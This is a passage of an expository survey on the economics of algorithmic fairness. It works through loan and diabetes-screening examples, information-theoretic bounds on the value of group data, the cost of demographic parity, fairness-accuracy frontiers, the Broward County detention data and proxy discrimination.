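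In the formula, the value of group information also depends on how many weak applicants each group has. If group B had only 200 weak applicants and everything else stayed the same, approving all the weak applicants would bring in 100 from A and lose 100 on B, so a group-blind lender would be indifferent between approving and refusing them. Group information would still be worth 100. If B had only 50 weak applicants, the blind lender would approve all the weak applicants and lose 25 on those from B, so group information would be worth only 25.

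### A large difference with a small value

In diabetes screening, knowing a person's group improves predictions much more than it improves decisions. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) uses survey data on about 18,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity.

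The estimates without race were badly off for some groups. About 2% of the Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1% had diabetes, and just under 1.5% of the White patients with an estimated risk of 2% did. Adding features such as family history, waist size and income did not remove these errors.

The researchers count each screening as a loss of 1 and each detected case as a gain of 70, so screening is worthwhile when the risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. For an Asian patient whose risk is estimated at 1% but is actually 2%, screening seems to lose 0.3 but really gains 0.4, so knowing the patient's race changes the decision.

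The two models gave the same recommendation for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients. Where the recommendations differed, the patient's risk was close to the cut-off, so the wrong decision made little difference. The average gain from using race and ethnicity was 0.015, or $1.50 per person if screening costs $100. Asian Americans gained the most, 0.077 on average, and Black and Hispanic Americans gained almost nothing.

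The same reasoning applies wherever people are spread smoothly around a cut-off. A correction of size d to the expected payoff can change the decision only for people within d of the cut-off, and it gains at most d for each of them. The total gain is therefore roughly proportional to d², so halving the difference between the groups cuts it to about a quarter. This scaling does not apply to the loan example, because all the weak applicants in a group have the same payoff.

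Coots and colleagues expect their result to apply to many other medical decisions, but not when resources are scarce. If there were only enough money to screen the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off would be a risk of about 6%, where screening is clearly worthwhile for the patient. Using race would then raise the benefit to racial minorities about tenfold. Part of that increase would be a transfer, because the number of places is fixed and each patient added displaces another.

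### An upper bound from mutual information

The exact formula requires each group's payoff in every context. A simpler calculation gives an upper bound on the value, using only the range of the payoffs and a measure of how strongly the outcome and the group depend on each other.

That measure is conditional mutual information, I(Y; S | X). Let p(x) be the probability of repayment at context x when the group is unknown. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a probability p is from a probability q:

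KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The conditional mutual information is the average of KL(p(x, s) ‖ p(x)) over all applicants. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero exactly when outcome and group are independent given the context.

Khodadadian and colleagues use conditional mutual information to measure how much a decision maker would lose by removing a feature from the inputs. The measure includes information that only that feature provides and information it provides in combination with others, but excludes information the remaining inputs also contain. If two features are copies of each other, the decision maker loses nothing by removing one. Likewise, if the context X already identifies a person's group S, I(Y; S | X) is zero, however much the groups differ.

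Suppose that the payoff from approving someone always lies within a range of width M, and that refusing pays zero. Then

value of group information per person ≤ M × √(I(Y; S | X) / 2).

The proof has three steps:

- At context x, the group-blind lender earns either the average payoff u(x) or zero, whichever is larger. When the group-aware lender approves someone from group s, it earns u(x, s), which exceeds u(x) by at most M × |p(x, s) − p(x)|. When it refuses, it earns zero, which is no more than the blind lender earns. The value is therefore at most M times the average of |p(x, s) − p(x)|.
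- Pinsker's inequality states that |p − q| ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q)/2), which replaces each difference in probability with a divergence.
- By Jensen's inequality, an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The average divergence is I(Y; S | X).

Hedman and colleagues prove the bound in this way for any loss between 0 and L, with L in place of M. The bound is also a special case of a result about how much is lost by replacing good data with degraded data. For this bound, the good data are context and group, and the degraded data are context alone. Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025) credit the general result to Györfi and colleagues in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*.

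In the second loan example, approving someone pays between −4 and 1, so M is 5. The mutual information is about 0.0019 nats among strong applicants and 0.0140 among weak ones, for an average of 0.0080. The bound is 5 × √0.0040, or about 0.32 per applicant. The true value is 0.05, less than a sixth of the bound.

Most of the gap arises in the first step, which gives 0.225. Of this, 0.05 comes from strong applicants, whose group doesn't affect any decision. The other 0.175 comes from weak applicants, whose payoffs lie 0.35 above and below their average of −0.15. The group-aware lender gains less than 0.35 on each of them. It earns 0.2 on a weak applicant in A, where the blind lender refuses and earns zero, and it gains nothing on a weak applicant in B, because both lenders refuse. Pinsker's and Jensen's inequalities then raise the figure from 0.225 to 0.32.

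Some of this slack is avoidable when the lender can only approve or refuse. The group-aware lender can gain only where u(x, s) is above the average u(x), and in each context the deviations above the average are exactly half the total, so the bound can be halved to 0.16. The halved bound is nearly exact in some cases. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1, a default costs 1, and in every context half the people repay with probability 0.55 and half with probability 0.45, depending on their group. The true value is then 0.05, and the halved bound is 0.0500 to four decimal places.

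The bound is close to the actual value there because a group-blind lender would be exactly indifferent about every applicant, so any information about repayment is enough to settle the decision. When people are spread smoothly around a cut-off, as in the diabetes data, the value of group information shrinks roughly in proportion to the mutual information, while the bound shrinks only with its square root. In the loan example, the bound guarantees that group information is worth at most 0.05 per applicant only if the mutual information is at most 0.0002 nats, or 0.0008 nats with the halved bound. The actual mutual information is at least ten times as high, yet group information is worth exactly 0.05 per applicant.

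Omanwar and colleagues derive a family of bounds that replace mutual information with other measures of divergence, and in some of their numerical examples these bounds are tighter. They would make little difference to the loan example, because its distributions are so close together that the Rényi and Jensen–Shannon versions almost coincide with the original. For lenders or insurers with no fixed maximum loss, it is more useful that some of the bounds allow unbounded losses, provided that extreme values are sufficiently rare.

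For one kind of decision maker, mutual information is the exact gain from knowing the group, rather than just a bound on it. Suppose a forecaster states a probability of repayment and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Hedman and colleagues show that knowing the group raises this forecaster's expected score by exactly the conditional mutual information. The forecaster benefits from every improvement in a probability, including those for strong applicants, which account for about an eighth of the forecaster's gain in the loan example. The lender gains nothing from these applicants, because a better probability helps the lender only when it moves someone across the cut-off.

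### The benefit-of-splitting

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) study the related question of how much accuracy a group-blind model loses. In *To Split or Not to Split*, they compare one model for everybody with separate models for each group, assuming that the true probabilities are known and that a model may be any function of the context. With limited data, a separate model can be worse for a small group, a problem covered with the estimation results later on.

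Let Lₛ(h) be the average error of a model h in group s. Their benefit-of-splitting is

min over h of [max over s of Lₛ(h)] − max over s of [min over h of Lₛ(h)].

The left expression is the error of the worst-served group under the blind model that makes this error smallest. The right expression is the worst-served group's error when each group has its own best model. Wang and colleagues measure error as the distance from the group's true probability, so the right expression is zero. The benefit-of-splitting is then the error that the best blind model must leave in at least one group.

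Write p₀(x) and p₁(x) for the probability of a good outcome in each of two groups, and P₀(x) and P₁(x) for the share of each group that has context x. With squared error, Wang and colleagues show that the benefit-of-splitting equals the maximum, over weights ω between 0 and 1, of

ω(1 − ω) × the sum over x of [p₁(x) − p₀(x)]² × P₀(x)P₁(x) / [ωP₀(x) + (1 − ω)P₁(x)].

For continuous contexts, the sum becomes an integral. The weight ω sets how much each group's error counts, and taking the maximum finds the weighting under which a single model does worst.

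The result depends on how much the two groups' outcome functions differ at a given context and how much the groups' contexts overlap. The product P₀(x)P₁(x) is zero wherever only one group is present, so a difference in outcomes matters only at contexts where both groups are found.

If the outcome functions are identical, as in the first loan example, the benefit is zero because the same model is right for both groups.

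If both groups have the same distribution of contexts, the formula reduces to a quarter of the average squared disagreement. The best single model predicts the midpoint between the two groups' probabilities, so its error for each group is half the difference. In the second loan example, the disagreements are 0.04 among strong applicants and 0.14 among weak ones, so the benefit is (0.0016 + 0.0196)/8 = 0.00265. With absolute instead of squared error, the benefit is half the average disagreement, or 0.045. More data or a more flexible model cannot reduce these errors unless the model uses group membership.

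If no context occurs in both groups, the benefit is again zero, even when the groups' outcome functions are completely different. Context is then a perfect proxy for group, so a group-blind model can use the correct group's probabilities in every context.

Between these extremes, Wang and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the benefit. For absolute error, one upper bound is proportional to √(1 − T), where T is the total variation distance between the groups' contexts, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For error measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the benefit exactly equals the largest value of the conditional mutual information I(Y; S | X) over all possible relative sizes of the two groups. This formula connects the benefit to the bound in the previous section.

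### Accuracy for the worst-served group and profit for the lender

The benefit-of-splitting concerns the group with the largest error, not the decision maker's profit. Wang and colleagues have in mind settings such as medical diagnosis, where a model should harm no group and be as accurate as possible for each. They analyse false positives and false negatives as well as forecast accuracy, again for the worst-served group.

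They also define a population version, which averages the absolute error over everyone instead of taking the worse of the two groups. The best blind model then copies, at each context, the probability of whichever group is more numerous there. All the error falls on the other group, and the population benefit is

the average over x of (the smaller group's share at x) × |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|.

The population benefit therefore can't exceed the minority's share of the population times the average disagreement among its members, the upper bound that Wang and colleagues give. If both groups have the same contexts as in the second loan example but A makes up only 10% of applicants, the population benefit drops from 0.045 to 0.009. The worst-group version stays at 0.045 because it weights both groups equally, whatever their size. Wang and colleagues see the population version's dependence on group size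 as a drawback, because a blind model that minimises average error may neglect a minority.

The decision maker's profit also depends on how many people are in each group. With 200 applicants in A and 1,800 in B, the lender would have only 100 weak applicants in A to gain from, and group information would be worth 20 instead of 100. The population version is therefore closer to what the lender cares about, and it provides another ceiling:

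value of group information per person ≤ M × population benefit.

The lender's shortfall at a context is the smaller of G(x) and L(x). When group matters, one group's payoff is positive and the other's is negative, so neither payoff is larger in size than the difference between them. That difference is at most M × |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|, so the shortfall is at most M × |p₁(x) − p₀(x)| times the share of the smaller group.

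Changing the mix of strong and weak applicants while keeping the four repayment rates fixed shows how far accuracy and profit can diverge. Each group has 1,000 applicants in every row.

| Strong applicants in A and B | Benefit-of-splitting, squared error | Population benefit, absolute error | Value of group information to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.00265 | 0.045 | 100 |
| 800 and 200 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 40 |
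| 200 and 800 | 0.0018 | 0.018 | 100 |
| 1,000 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing the overlap lowers both measures of accuracy. When A has 800 strong applicants, it also lowers the lender's gain, because A has only 200 weak applicants left to approve. When A has 200 strong applicants, both accuracy measures are the same as in the row above, but the gain is back at 100. The blind lender has 800 weak applicants from A and 200 from B, so it approves them all. If it knew each applicant's group, it could reject the weak ones from B and avoid losing 100 on them.

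When each group has 500 strong applicants, the only effect of using group information is that 500 more people in A get loans. In the last case, where A has 200 strong applicants and B has 800, the only effect is that 200 fewer people in B get loans. The lender gains 100 in both cases.

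## What equal acceptance rates cost the decision maker

Demographic parity can cost a lender money even when similar people from different groups repay at the same rate, as in the first loan example, whereas group-blindness costs money only when those rates differ. The cost of demographic parity depends on how many decisions have to change and how much each is worth to the lender.

### How a penalty on unequal rates moves the threshold

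Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, study a decision maker that is penalized when approval rates differ. They treat each decision as a guess about the applicant's group, where approval means group A and denial means group B. In the first loan example, the lender approves 60% of A and 30% of B, so the guess is wrong for 40% of A and 30% of B, or 35% on average. The gap in approval rates always equals 1 minus twice this average error, here 0.3. When the rates are equal, the average error is 50%, the same as guessing at random.

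Profit and parity are then both averages over applicants, so the lender can weigh one against the other for each person. Write q(x) for the probability that an applicant with context x belongs to A, and g(A) and g(B) for the groups' shares of all applicants. The best rule follows in three steps:

- Approving someone from A widens the gap in proportion to 1/g(A), and approving someone from B narrows it in proportion to 1/g(B). The expected effect of approving an applicant with context x is therefore q(x)/g(A) − (1 − q(x))/g(B), which simplifies to [q(x) − g(A)] / [g(A)g(B)].
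- With the payoffs of the loan examples, an applicant who repays with probability p(x) is worth 5(p(x) − 0.8). The lender subtracts k times the effect on the gap, where k is the size of the penalty.
- It approves the applicant if the result is positive, which means that

p(x) > 0.8 + λ[q(x) − g(A)], with λ = k / [5g(A)g(B)].

A is the group with the higher approval rate, so λ is positive. If an applicant's context gives no information about group membership, q(x) = g(A) and the threshold stays at 0.8. If the groups are equally large and λ is 0.2, an applicant who is 90% likely to belong to A needs a repayment probability of 0.88, and one who is 10% likely to belong to A needs only 0.72.

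A heavier penalty moves the thresholds further. Menon and Williamson show that for any limit on the gap, including zero, some λ gives the best rule under that limit. The lender may need a lottery for applicants exactly at their threshold.

A lender can build this rule from two ordinary forecasts, one of whether an applicant will repay and one of which group the applicant belongs to, and can change λ later without retraining either. Menon and Williamson tried this on the German credit data, grouping applicants by whether they were over 25. When they demanded a high degree of fairness, their method predicted repayment better than an existing method that builds the constraint into training. They also derive the rule for a penalty on violations of equal opportunity, where the correction multiplies the repayment probability instead of being added to the threshold.

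### One threshold for each group

If the lender knows each applicant's group, q(x) is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. The formula then gives two fixed thresholds:

A: 0.8 + λg(B)

B: 0.8 − λg(A).

The smaller group's threshold moves further. If A makes up 90% of applicants and λ is 0.2, the thresholds are 0.82 for A and 0.62 for B. Each decision in a small group has a larger effect on that group's approval rate, so the lender will accept a larger loss on each one. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses thresholds of the same form for a decision maker whose only other goal is to be right as often as possible. Those thresholds start at one half, and each group's shift is inversely proportional to its share of the population.

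In the first loan example, the groups are equally large, and a λ of 0.2 gives thresholds of 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. These equal the repayment probabilities of strong and weak applicants, so the lender is indifferent between approving and rejecting strong applicants in A and weak applicants in B. This is why it earned the same amount at every common approval rate between 30% and 60%.

A group-blind lender in that example needs a much heavier penalty before it satisfies parity. Two thirds of strong applicants come from A, so the threshold for strong applicants reaches 0.9 only when λ is 0.6. Weak applicants, whose threshold is then about 0.72, still don't qualify, so the lender can satisfy parity only by refusing everyone.

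### The cost of each changed decision

Menon and Williamson calculate the total cost of parity as an average over the whole population. Each person whose decision changes contributes the distance between their probability of a good outcome and the original threshold, and everyone else contributes zero. With these loans, a distance of 0.1 is worth 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the lender.

This agrees with the first loan example. Under parity at 30%, 300 strong applicants in A lose their loans. They are 0.1 above the threshold, so the cost is 300 × 0.5 = 150. Parity at 60% also costs 150, because it gives loans to 300 weak applicants in B who are 0.1 below the threshold.

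Menon and Williamson measure the cost of each fair rule against the best unconstrained rule that uses the same inputs. For a group-blind lender, this cost therefore leaves out the value of group information. The full gain from unfairness is the cost plus that value, which is zero in the first loan example but not in general.

Parity costs the lender less when many applicants are close to the threshold. Suppose 1,000 applicants in group A have repayment probabilities spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, and 1,000 in group B have probabilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. Without a constraint, the lender approves 50% of A and 25% of B and earns 312.5.

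| Permitted gap in approval rates | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Changed decisions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points or more | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5 points | 0.825 | 0.775 | 125 | 7.8 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.75 | 250 | 31.3 |

Full parity costs this lender 10% of its profit, compared with a third in the first loan example. Closing the second half of the gap costs more than the first half (23.4 compared with 7.8) because the lender starts with the applicants closest to the threshold and then has to move further from it.

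Menon and Williamson prove that, when unfairness is measured by the difference in approval rates, removing each percentage point of that difference costs at least as much as removing the one before. A regulator that permits a small gap therefore saves the lender more than a proportional share of the cost of equal rates, unless the cost rises in a straight line, as it does in the first loan example.

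Sakata and Fukuchi use the same relationship to design a classifier. They calculate that a decision maker who relaxes parity slightly regains more accuracy if many people are close to the thresholds of the fairest rule. Their training method therefore moves people's estimated probabilities towards those thresholds.

### Alignment between outcome and group

If the lender's best unconstrained rule leaves a gap of ten percentage points between the groups' acceptance rates, a regulation that permits a gap of ten points or more costs the lender nothing. The size of the unconstrained gap depends on what Menon and Williamson call alignment, the extent to which the same people score high on both the forecast of the outcome and the forecast of group membership.

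For a group-blind rule, the gap in approval rates equals

E[π(x) × (q(x) − g(A))] / [g(A)g(B)].

In the first loan example, 45% of applicants get a loan, and each recipient has a two-thirds chance of being from A, so the gap in acceptance rates is 0.45 × (1/6) / 0.25 = 0.3. The gap is large when most applicants above the repayment threshold have contexts that make them likely to be from A, and small when context is a weak predictor of group.

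The gap can also be small when context predicts group well. Suppose an applicant's postcode identifies their group perfectly and their income predicts repayment very well, but every postcode has the same mix of incomes. The lender then already approves the same share of both groups. Requiring equal acceptance rates doesn't reduce the lender's gain, because the forecasts of group and repayment, though both good, are not aligned.

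Menon and Williamson illustrate this with people spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Suppose everyone above 0 would repay a loan, and everyone above some point t belongs to group A, with the rest in B. If t is 0, everyone in A would repay and no one in B would, so a lender that approves all the good borrowers approves all of A and none of B. If t is 0.5, it also approves a third of B, and the gap falls from 100 points to 67. Everyone on this line is certain either to repay or to default, so they are all equally far from the approval threshold, and the cost of closing the remaining gap rises in a straight line. If the probability of repayment instead increases gradually along the line, the cost rises slowly at first and then faster.

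Requiring equal acceptance rates can reduce the decision maker's gain even when groups have the same average outcome. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk of reoffending, one of which had more people at high risk. Applying a single risk threshold to both groups still led to more detentions in that group.

### The cost for scores and salaries

Many decision makers choose a number, such as a salary, a premium or a grade, rather than a yes or no. Demographic parity then requires the whole distribution of that number to be the same in every group. If the decision maker's loss is the squared difference between the number and the true outcome, the best fair rule and the extra loss it causes both have exact formulas.

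*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the rule for a decision maker that knows each person's group. The decision maker starts with the best unconstrained prediction, such as a candidate's market salary, and finds the candidate's rank within their own group. It then takes the salary at that rank in every group and averages these salaries, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

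For example, suppose the market salary is $40,000 for a candidate at the 70th percentile of the minority and $50,000 for one at the 70th percentile of the majority, and the majority makes up 75% of candidates. Both then get 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.75 × 50,000 = $47,500. Chzhen and colleagues point out that this pair costs the employer more than before, here $95,000 instead of $90,000. But there are three majority candidates for each minority candidate, so three people lose $2,500 for every one who gains $7,500, and the employer's total wage bill stays the same.

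Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, derive the same rule and calculate its cost. They measure the difference between two groups' scores with the squared Wasserstein distance. For single numbers, this is the average squared difference between the scores at the same rank:

W²(A, B) = the average over all ranks t of [Q_A(t) − Q_B(t)]²,

where Q_A(t) is the score at rank t in group A. The cost of parity is the average squared Wasserstein distance between each group's original scores and the common fair distribution. Both papers assume that scores vary smoothly.

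With two groups, the fair score at rank t is g(A)Q_A(t) + g(B)Q_B(t). Members of A therefore move by g(B) times the difference between the groups, and members of B by g(A) times the difference. The average squared movement is

[g(A)g(B)² + g(B)g(A)²] × W²(A, B) = g(A)g(B) × W²(A, B).

If both groups' scores are normally distributed, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the difference at each rank is (μ_A − μ_B) + (σ_A − σ_B)z, where z is the score at that rank in a standard normal distribution. Since z averages zero and z² averages one,

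cost of parity = g(A)g(B) × [(μ_A − μ_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)²].

Suppose A makes up 70% of applicants and has predicted scores with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and B has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14. The cost is

0.7 × 0.3 × (10² + 4²) = 0.21 × 116 = 24.36.

If the original predictions had an average squared error of 100, parity raises it to 124.36, so the typical error grows from 10 points to about 11.2. The fair scores have a mean of 57 and a standard deviation of 11.2 in both groups. Someone one standard deviation above their group's mean gets 68.2, whether their original score was 70 in A or 64 in B. If the two means were equal, parity would still add 0.21 × 16 = 3.36 to the average squared error because the groups' spreads differ.

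Requiring the same scores for both groups can make forecasts much less accurate even where parity costs a lender nothing, as in the earlier case of one group worth 10 per applicant and another worth 1. If the groups are equally large, a forecaster under this rule does best by giving everyone 5.5, for an average squared error of 20.25. The lender only needs to know which side of the threshold each applicant is on, but any change to an accurate score adds to the forecaster's error. Le Gouic and colleagues therefore warn that their formula does not give the cost of parity for yes-or-no decisions.

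More recent work applies the formula to other definitions of fairness. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) averages the groups' distributions in the same way, but separately among people who have the same value of another variable.

### Errors in each group and the gap between them

So far this section has measured the decision maker's total loss, but a regulator may also want to know how accurate the decisions are for each group. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Political Economy*) describes every rule by two numbers, the average loss in each group. A rule is more accurate if both numbers are lower, and fairer if they are closer together. Unlike demographic parity, this definition of fairness compares the groups' losses rather than their approval rates.

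One rule dominates another if it is at least as good on each group's loss and on the gap between the two losses, and better on at least one of these three measures. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the outcomes that no feasible rule dominates. Each point on it is the best choice for someone who values accuracy in both groups and a small gap. That person might want the lowest total loss, want the worse-off group to do as well as possible, or care mainly about equality.

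The shape of the frontier depends on which group has the lower loss under the rule that is best for A and which has the lower loss under the rule that is best for B. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower loss under its own best rule, and group-skewed if the same group has the lower loss under both rules.

Every move along the frontier helps one group and hurts the other when inputs are group-balanced. If inputs are group-skewed, the frontier also has a part where both groups' losses rise while the gap between them shrinks. Liang and colleagues conclude that fairness can justify making decisions less accurate for both groups if and only if the inputs are group-skewed.

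The first loan example is group-skewed. The decision maker has a loss of 4 for approving someone who defaults and 1 for refusing someone who would repay. The best rule for both groups is to approve strong applicants and refuse weak ones. Under this rule, the average loss is 0.52 in group A and 0.61 in group B. It is higher in B because B has more weak applicants, and even the best decision about a weak applicant has a higher expected loss than the best decision about a strong one.

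A group-blind lender can close this gap at the lowest cost by refusing 60% of the strong applicants at random, which raises the average loss to 0.70 in both groups. A lender that knows applicants' groups can refuse 30% of the strong applicants in A and leave its decisions in B unchanged, which gives both groups an average loss of 0.61. The first method costs the lender 270 and the second costs it 90. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when a rule may use group, moving along the frontier towards equality raises only the better-off group's loss.

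In another version of the problem, a regulator controls which data a bank or hospital may use, while the bank or hospital chooses the rule and cares only about accuracy. The regulator can ban an input, make it coarser or add noise to it. If the other inputs are not group-skewed, banning group identity is worse for every regulator, however it weighs accuracy against fairness. The 2024 draft requires strict balance, which excludes the case where a single rule is best for both groups and gives them equal losses.

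Suppose a high reading on a medical test indicates disease in group A but health in group B, and the test is right 90% of the time in each. Half of each group is ill. A clinic that doesn't know patients' groups and treats everyone with a high reading misjudges 10% of A and 90% of B. Treating everyone with a low reading instead reverses these figures. The clinic can make the two error rates equal only at 50%. If it knows each patient's group, it misjudges only 10% of each, so it makes fewer errors overall and has the same error rate in both groups.

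With group-skewed inputs, at least one kind of regulator loses nothing from the ban on group data. In the first loan example, a regulator that cares only about the total loss does not need group data, because the best rule is the same for both groups. A regulator that wants equal losses does benefit from the data, because equality costs 90 with it and 270 without it.

Banning group data can also make other bans attractive. Liang and colleagues prove that when group identity is allowed as an input, banning any other input that would change some decisions in each group is worse for every regulator. This no longer holds when group identity is banned. In one of their examples, a signal is always right about one group and right 60% of the time about the other. Revealing it reduces errors from 50% to zero in the first group but only from 50% to 40% in the second, so a regulator concerned only with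 the gap between the groups' error rates would rather hide it. They suggest that, for this reason, the Supreme Court's decision against race-conscious admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, may lead some universities to drop test scores.

The 2024 draft tests two health datasets for skew. In records of 48,784 patients, the researchers predicted who would have the greatest health needs. The rule that was most accurate for Black patients had error rates of 4.2% for Black patients and 1.9% for White patients. The rule that was most accurate for White patients had error rates of 4.9% and 1.8%. The inputs are group-skewed because White patients had the lower error rate under both rules. Someone who put enough weight on equality might therefore accept more errors for both groups. In 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, the error rate in predicting hospital readmission was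 about 39% for both men and women under either group's best rule, so there was almost no conflict between fairness and accuracy.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) apply the framework to demographic parity. They describe a rule by its error rate in each of the two groups and the gap between their acceptance rates, and show how to estimate the frontier when outcomes are known only for people who were accepted. They also derive a test for whether parity can ever justify a rule that is less accurate for both groups.

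### Broward County

One of the first estimates of these losses came from the American debate about pretrial detention. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a court that wants to prevent violent crime but counts each detention as a harm. The court's best rules are like the lender's. Without constraints, it does best with a single threshold on the risk of violent reoffending. Under demographic parity, it generally does best with a separate threshold for each race.

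The same result holds for predictive equality, which requires equal detention rates across races among people who would not reoffend. A third constraint, conditional statistical parity, requires equal detention rates across races among people who share certain legitimate characteristics, here the number of prior convictions. The best rule under this constraint has a threshold for each combination of race and number of prior convictions.

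The researchers estimated the costs with ProPublica's records of 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Because COMPAS risk scores are coarse and their developer did not fit them to this county, the researchers trained their own model on everything in the records except race. It gave a random reoffender a higher risk score than a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve this figure.

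Every rule in the comparison detains 30% of defendants. "Low-risk" detainees are people the court would have released if it had considered only public safety.

| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

Under demographic parity, the court detains about 5 low-risk people out of every 100 defendants and releases 5 higher-risk people in their place. A court that could also change the total number of detentions might lose somewhat less by satisfying parity, because it would have more rules to choose from.

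The unconstrained rule also harms defendants. It detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

### The argument for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues defend the unconstrained rule on moral and legal grounds as well as on safety grounds. A single threshold holds everyone to the same standard, while under separate thresholds a court may release a black defendant and detain an equally dangerous white defendant. Separate thresholds would also probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to racial classifications.

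On this view, unequal detention rates are weak evidence of unequal treatment. A group's detention rate depends on both the risk threshold and the share of its members above it, so two groups may have very different rates under the same threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The people at the margin, whose risk is just high enough for detention, reveal the threshold a court applies, but the detention rate also counts everyone whose risk is higher.

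However, a single threshold does not guarantee equal treatment, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves show. In their example, 20% of both black and white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. A malicious official uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and scores them all at 20%. Every score is accurate on average and everyone faces the same threshold, yet the court detains the black defendants scored at 40% and no white defendants. The argument for a single threshold therefore requires scores that use the available information equally well for everyone.

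Critics can also object that the scores measure the wrong thing, because the Broward County data record arrests, not crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods may exaggerate the risk of black defendants relative to white ones. They consider this less of a problem for violent crime, because the racial make-up of people arrested for it roughly matches what victims and offenders report. If the bias is serious, the obvious remedy is to correct the scores and apply a single threshold. This would not generally produce equal detention rates, so bias in the scores is not enough to justify requiring them.

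Accurate scores raise a different objection. Liang and colleagues note that even perfect predictions of crime would not address the historical inequities that have led to different rates of offending. Someone may be more likely to reoffend because of poor schools or past discrimination, and a single threshold then adds detention to those disadvantages. Chzhen and colleagues similarly note that the market salary may itself be discriminatory. Their formula counts every departure from that salary as an error, even one that corrects an injustice.

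Defenders of a single threshold can accept all this and still doubt that courts should compensate for the injustice by releasing more dangerous defendants, who may harm people who did nothing to cause it. Whether to compensate may depend on the decision, since refusing a loan and detaining a defendant have different consequences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that lending preferentially to minorities could eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth. For pretrial detention, they suggest that courts could reduce the harm without separate thresholds by collecting better data, raising the detention threshold for everyone, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

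## How proxies recover the gain when group data are withheld

A lender that has to ignore group membership can still learn something about it from an applicant's postcode, first name or shopping history. These are proxy features, which are permitted inputs that carry information about the protected attribute. One feature, such as the name on a CV, is sometimes enough, but other proxies combine many features, such as all the websites a person visits. Good proxies can let the lender keep some or all of the value of group information without violating group-blindness.

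In the extreme case, the permitted features redundantly encode the attribute. Lipton and colleagues define this to mean that a known function g gives s = g(x) for everybody. The lender can then rewrite any group-aware rule π(x, s) as π(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking S as an input, so group-blindness doesn't reduce the lender's gain. Lipton and colleagues consider exact encoding unlikely in practice and partial encoding common.

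Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, used AUC to measure how well the other features predict the protected attribute in datasets that fairness researchers often use. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data, 0.79 for age in the German credit data and 0.93 for sex in a census dataset on income. For sex in a collection of chest X-rays, where the information is in the image itself and can't be removed by deleting a column, it was 0.998.

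### Why models find proxies

A model trained to predict an outcome can use proxies without anyone choosing them, because it gives weight to any feature that improves the prediction. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that scores job applicants by their degree, either maths or statistics. The two degrees are equally valuable, but 80% of the maths graduates are men and 80% of the statistics graduates are women. Suppose men also tend to have more coding experience, which the job requires but the model does not have as an input. If this difference raises men's true scores from 5 to 6 and lowers women's from 5 to 4, the best prediction is 5.6 for a maths graduate and 4.4 for a statistics graduate. Statistics graduates are scored 1.2 points lower only because most of them are women. If the model had the applicant's sex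 as an input, the degree would not affect the prediction.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that proxy discrimination is almost inevitable when the law forbids using a trait that predicts the outcome and the permitted data do not capture the same information more directly. Banning the obvious proxies does little, because the model then relies on less obvious ones. The firm may never notice, since it sees only that the model works.

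They distinguish a proxy from a coincidence with the example of a life insurer. Its model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which are genetic variants that greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic risk, because it would stop predicting claims in a model that already included each person's genetic risk. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher price falls mostly on black customers, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race. For a feature F that is purely a proxy,

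P(Y = 1 | X, F, S) = P(Y = 1 | X, S),

although F does improve the prediction when S is missing. Many real features are partly proxies. A postcode may predict default because a local factory has closed and also because of who lives there.

Someone who looks only at the rule's decisions can detect a disparity but not its cause. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) makes this point and proposes algorithms that search for proxies inside a model.

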